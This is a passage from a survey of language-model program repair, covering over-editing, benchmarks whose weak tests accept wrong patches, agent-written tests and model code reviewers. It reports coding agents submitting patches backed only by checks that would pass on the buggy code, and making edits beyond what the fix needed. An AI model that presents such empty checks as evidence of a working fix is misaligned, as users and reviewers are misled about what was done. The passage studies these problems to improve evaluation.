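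Some bugs have a good fix that looks quite different from the planted one, so a change with a large excess may still be necessary. One annotator therefore examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess, without knowing which model had written them. The annotator found clearly unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and marked four as unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained needless edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%).

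That percentage applies only to high-excess repairs. In a larger set of 8,195 passing repairs from five models, 530 (6.5%) had an excess of at least 0.5, and about a third of the set were no larger than the known fix.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort those 530 repairs by what the extra code did, and a repair could fall into several categories. Broad checks and fallbacks appeared in 64%, and 63% solved the task in a new way instead of correcting the old solution. Another category, changes to the function's return value or side effects, covered 35%. For example, one program was meant to write its measurements as separate lines, but the repaired version wrote them as a single list.

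### Whether over-editing is the same failure

In these patches the model repaired the bug, so over-editing differs from the failure in the `&&` example, where the right edit was missing. The two can occur together. *PAFT* (2026) describes a bug that needed a one-token fix. The model's patch contained the fix but failed the tests because it also rewrote a condition and moved a statement.

They could also share a cause. Input checks and error handling are common in published code, so a model may add them wherever a function looks unprotected. But Zhu and colleagues do not measure how often such additions occur in the models' training data, and two of their results suggest other causes matter at least as much.

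Across 50 combinations of model and setting, the instruction to preserve the code lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of passing repairs by 2.3 percentage points, without further training. Frequency could still play a role, because the instruction is part of x in the odds calculation. But the paper proposes a simpler explanation, that the models treat the request as a call for robust code. The standard wording, "fix and complete" the function, may encourage this.

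The reward also affects over-editing, because a reward that depends only on tests doesn't penalize harmless additions. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward for correctness alone, its excess was 0.189. Adding a penalty for unnecessary changes reduced the excess to 0.050, while the share of passing repairs rose from 73.5% to 78.2%. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) likewise attributes over-editing to training for correctness alone and reports more precise repairs with a reward that accounts for edit size.

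### Unneeded code in larger projects

Short functions with planted bugs are well suited to measuring unnecessary edits, but they differ from the tasks coding agents handle. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models. They undid each block of changed lines separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

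On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' patches. On the larger feature requests of DeepSWE, the shares were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

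Whether agents do better than developers depends on how one decides which code is needed. Tests miss some useful code, so Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed the program's behavior in the same way as the developer's patch. This moved agents on SWE-bench Verified from 2.3 percentage points better than developers to 4.5 points worse. The standard favors developers because it takes their patches as the model of what is needed.

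Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers could examine further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an exception on inputs near the tested ones. The rest were redundant guards and duplicate checks. Of all 3,987 unneeded blocks, 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing the fix. Only 154 came from steps in which it was exploring or reproducing the problem, so most were not left over from debugging.

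Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks of code per task. When the researchers asked models to justify every part of their own patches and drop what they could not justify, the models removed about a third of the unneeded code, but around one in three of the blocks they dropped had been needed.

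## What extra candidates, compilers and tests can catch

A repair tool can generate many patches for the same bug and discard the bad ones, instead of relying on the model's first patch. This works only if a correct patch is among the candidates and the tool, or a person, can pick it out.

### Fifty guesses per bug

Tufano and colleagues let their models return up to 50 candidates per bug and counted a bug as fixed if any candidate matched the developer's version exactly.

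| Candidates per bug | Small methods fixed | Medium methods fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.22% | 3.22% |
| 5 | 27.33% | 13.12% |
| 10 | 36.31% | 17.82% |
| 25 | 45.14% | 23.80% |
| 50 | 50.16% | 28.55% |

With 50 candidates per method, the model fixed 2,927 small methods, but its first guess was right for only 538 of them (18%). It often gave the right fix a high probability, but not the highest. Luck doesn't explain this, because replacing just one token in a 30-token method with another from the 430-word vocabulary allows almost 13,000 different patches.

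Extra candidates may also help with missing guards, since beam search can keep a null check that greedy decoding would drop.

But the gains shrink quickly. Going from one candidate to five fixed another 1,057 small methods, while going from 45 to 50 fixed only 28.

The table also leaves out the work of choosing among candidates. The researchers could recognise the right one because they had the developer's fix, which a user would not have. About one in 100 of the model's 291,750 candidates for the small methods matched the developer's version, compared with about one in 175 for the medium methods. Some candidates that didn't match may also have worked.

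A parser rules out few candidates. With 50 candidates per bug, 82% of the output for small methods and 85% for medium methods was valid Java, so about 41 or 42 of the 50 remain. The model generates all 50 in less than a second, so checking them takes far longer than generating them.

### From 1,200 patches to 25

Chi and colleagues filtered their patches more strictly, by compiling and testing them. They took 120 vulnerabilities from five Java projects, trained SeqTrans on other projects, and generated ten patches for each vulnerability. They stopped at ten because these checks took so long.

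| Filter | Patches left | Removed at this step | What the filter can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | | |
| Compiler | 438 | 63.5% | Broken grammar, unknown names, types that do not fit |
| FindBugs, a static analyser | 413 | 5.7% | Code that resembles known mistakes |
| The project's tests | 49 | 88.1% | Wrong behavior on the tested inputs |
| Manual check by two of the authors | 25 | 49.0% | Behavior that differs from the developer's fix |

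The compiler removed the most patches (762), but the tests removed the largest share of the patches they checked. FindBugs removed only 25. It gave more warnings, but most were unrelated to the vulnerable statements, and Chi and colleagues wonder whether the step is worthwhile.

Of the 120 vulnerabilities, 98 had at least one patch that compiled, 30 had one that also passed the tests, and 21 had a correct one. For the other nine of those 30, every patch that passed was wrong, so anyone who relied on the tests alone would have applied a wrong patch in at least nine cases.

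Filters can also discard correct source code changes. Many of the original fixes changed configuration files or added a library, which SeqTrans cannot do. A patch that changed the source code correctly could therefore fail the tests because the rest of the fix was missing. The counts don't show how often this happened.

These filters catch some of the failures in earlier sections better than others. A compiler rejects an invented name, and it rejects an incomplete multi-part edit if the parts have to agree on a name or type. But a patch without a necessary null check compiles, and it passes every test in which the variable is not null. If all ten candidates lack the same necessary edit, a filter can only reject them all.

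### Why tests miss some errors

A test distinguishes a wrong patch from a right one only if it runs the affected code, uses an input on which the two patches produce different results, and checks those results. A test can run a changed line without checking what the line does, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies.

In the failed repair that replaced `first && second` with `first.equals(second)`, the developer's fix was `first && !second`. If the only test sets `first` to false and `second` to true, all three versions return false and the test passes. The buggy line gives a wrong answer only when `first` is true, and the model's line is then wrong too, so any test that exposes the bug would also catch the misplaced edit.

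Missing guards are harder to catch because they matter only for unusual inputs. Suppose a value is null in 1% of cases and the tests try 20 cases at random. The probability that none of them includes a null is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Developers often test unusual values on purpose, but if they didn't think of null values when they wrote the code, they may not have thought of them when they wrote the tests either. Measuring which lines the tests run doesn't reveal the omission, because a missing null check has no line to run.

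Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show a similar omission in *SWE-ABS*. An issue in the web framework Django asked for a database password to go into an environment variable, which can only hold text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first:

```
subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Coding agents produced 25 patches that omitted the `str()` call for converting the password to text. All 25 passed the benchmark's test because its password, `secret`, was already text. They would fail if the password were a number.

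A patch can also weaken an existing check. In an example from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), the mathematics library SymPy rejected ordinary points as having "imaginary coordinates" when automatic evaluation was off. The developer corrected the check, but the agent CodeStory skipped it whenever evaluation was off. Both versions accept the point (1, 2), and only a test with an imaginary coordinate shows that CodeStory's patch also accepts invalid points.

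### Wrong patches that benchmarks accepted

Several teams have re-examined patches that benchmarks counted as successes. Wang and colleagues studied 877 such patches, which three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developer's, or the other way round. These tests revealed a difference in behavior for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference is not always an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

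From these figures, they estimate that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong. If all the undecided cases were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Neither figure includes errors that the tests missed.

Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the developer's version because they changed additional behavior, often by handling extra cases, and only four because they lacked a change. Agents may omit edits more often than this suggests, because a patch that omits an important edit is more likely to fail the benchmark's own tests, which would exclude it from the sample. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported issue but broke something else, and six fixed the issue only for some inputs.

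Yu and colleagues examined a much larger set, 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the same benchmark. They strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for code that was connected to the developer's change but that no test ran. Then it wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, along with new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%). The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

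Some of the rejected patches may be valid, because the model had seen the developer's fix when it wrote the tests. Wu and colleagues note that *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks and found new tests in 53 of them that depended on details of the developer's version. It revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but similar ones could remain.

Human maintainers rejected even more patches, although partly for other reasons. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 agent-written patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR estimates that they would reject about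 half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers also rejected code for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so that figure is not the share of wrong patches. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to the reviews. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

Harder benchmarks have similar problems. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one. In 9.4% of all tasks, the problem they named most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. In other tasks, the tests reject correct patches for lacking details that the task description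 doesn't mention.

Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% at its launch. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks. Those solutions may be right, but passing the tests is weak evidence that they are. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Outside benchmarks, a new bug often has no test that exposes it, so a coding agent writes one. If the agent has misunderstood the bug, its test may contain the same misunderstanding as its patch.

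Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which models wrote patches and a separate tool generated tests from the issue. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated tests, 50 (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, it was 58 of 176 (33%). When the models revised their patches using the results of the generated tests, the number that passed those tests rose by 22 for each model. But the number that passed them and still failed the hidden tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so about six in ten of the apparent gains were false.

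Many of an agent's own checks have nothing to do with the bug. Suppose a program formats dates wrongly for some countries, and the agent tests only that the output is text. The test passes, but it would have passed before the repair too. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how common such checks are by re-running those of an agent based on GPT-5.6-sol on the original buggy code and on the developer's fix.

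Xu and Wu found that 46% of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare provided no evidence that the bug was gone. In 23.8% of the runs without extra feedback, the agent submitted a patch backed only by such checks. In another set of runs, they told the agent when its test also passed on the buggy code. The rate of patches submitted on inadequate evidence was then 7.8 percentage points lower than after a general reminder, but they detected no change in how many bugs the agent fixed.

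The best current models can write tests that reject most wrong patches, but these tests also reject many correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran the tests on 82,579 patches, using the official tests to decide which patches were correct. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones.

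In one task, GPT-5.6-sol's test required an error for an empty setting, although the issue did not specify one. It also did not check the order of network addresses, which the official tests check. As a result, one correct patch failed the test and a wrong one passed.

GPT-5.6-sol's tests reproduced the bug and classified every patch correctly in only 9.2% of the tasks. This standard is strict, since each task has about 133 patches on average. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce, and the official tests they relied on are sometimes wrong.

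The value of such tests as a filter depends on how many candidates are correct to begin with. If a share π of the candidates is correct, and the tests accept a share a of the correct ones and reject a share r of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted patches that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

At GPT-5.6-sol's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect patches, 81% of accepted patches are correct if half the candidates are, but only about 8% are if 2% of the candidates are correct, as with SeqTrans. With the same filter, an accepted patch is therefore much more likely to be correct when the model writing the patches is already good. This may partly explain why half of SeqTrans's test-passing patches were wrong, compared with perhaps one to three in ten on SWE-bench Verified, although the tests also differ.

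Imperfect tests can still improve repair. In *REAgent* (2026), using generated tests helped even though, on average, only 23% to 46% of them both reproduced the bug and passed with the developer's fix.

### Models as reviewers

A reviewer can notice a missing guard by reading the code, even if no test covers it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent, based on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging a change and 64.2% of those they had noticed only afterwards. The agents did worse on large and varied changes, on bug fixes, and on bugs that required reasoning about distant code. Some of these conditions also make repair difficult, so a model reviewer may be least reliable on the model-written patches that most need checking.

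*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the strongest agent detected only about a third of known defects, a much lower figure. The two benchmarks use different defects, so it is unclear which figure is closer to what a typical project could expect.

Model reviewers also raise false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which 12 current models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The paper also cites an older finding that a model judged code too harshly for lacking error handling it didn't need. An agent that follows such reviews could add the superfluous guards described earlier.

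Detailed prompts can lead models to report errors that do not exist, according to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), so asking for a more thorough review does not reliably help. Combining checkers that run the code with checkers that only read it seems more promising, because earlier work cited in *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found that the two have different strengths and work best together.

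### Warning that an edit is likely to be rare

Since models do worse on rare edits, a tool could warn the reviewer when a piece of code probably needs one. Zhou and colleagues trained CodeBERT to predict, from the input alone, whether an example belongs to the head or the tail. Guessing would be right about half the time. The classifier was right for 84.4% of examples from the task of predicting library calls, 81.7% from naming types of vulnerability and 66.7% from code revision, the task closest to repair.

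The study did not measure how much such a warning would help a reviewer, but its other results allow a rough estimate. The table below combines the classifier's accuracy with CodeT5's accuracy on the head and the tail. It assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on both halves and that its mistakes are independent of whether CodeT5's output is right.

| Task | CodeT5 right, with warning | CodeT5 right, without warning |
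|---|---|---|
| Library calls | 41% | 50% |
| Type of vulnerability | 56% | 76% |
| Code revision | 14% | 19% |

For code revision, the warning hardly changes what a reviewer should do. About four in five outputs without a warning are still wrong, so the reviewer has to check them all. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a tool could advise users to disregard outputs with a warning, but on these figures that would discard about 42% of the correct revisions. Even a perfect classifier would not make the remaining outputs trustworthy, because CodeT5 also gets most head examples wrong.

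The warning is more useful for naming vulnerabilities, where most predictions without a warning are right and a reviewer with little time could start with those that have one. In repair, it might work better for deciding which bugs get more candidates or a stronger model, since it is available before the first patch exists. But the rarity score it is based on also rises with the number of edits, so the classifier may partly be predicting how much code has to change.
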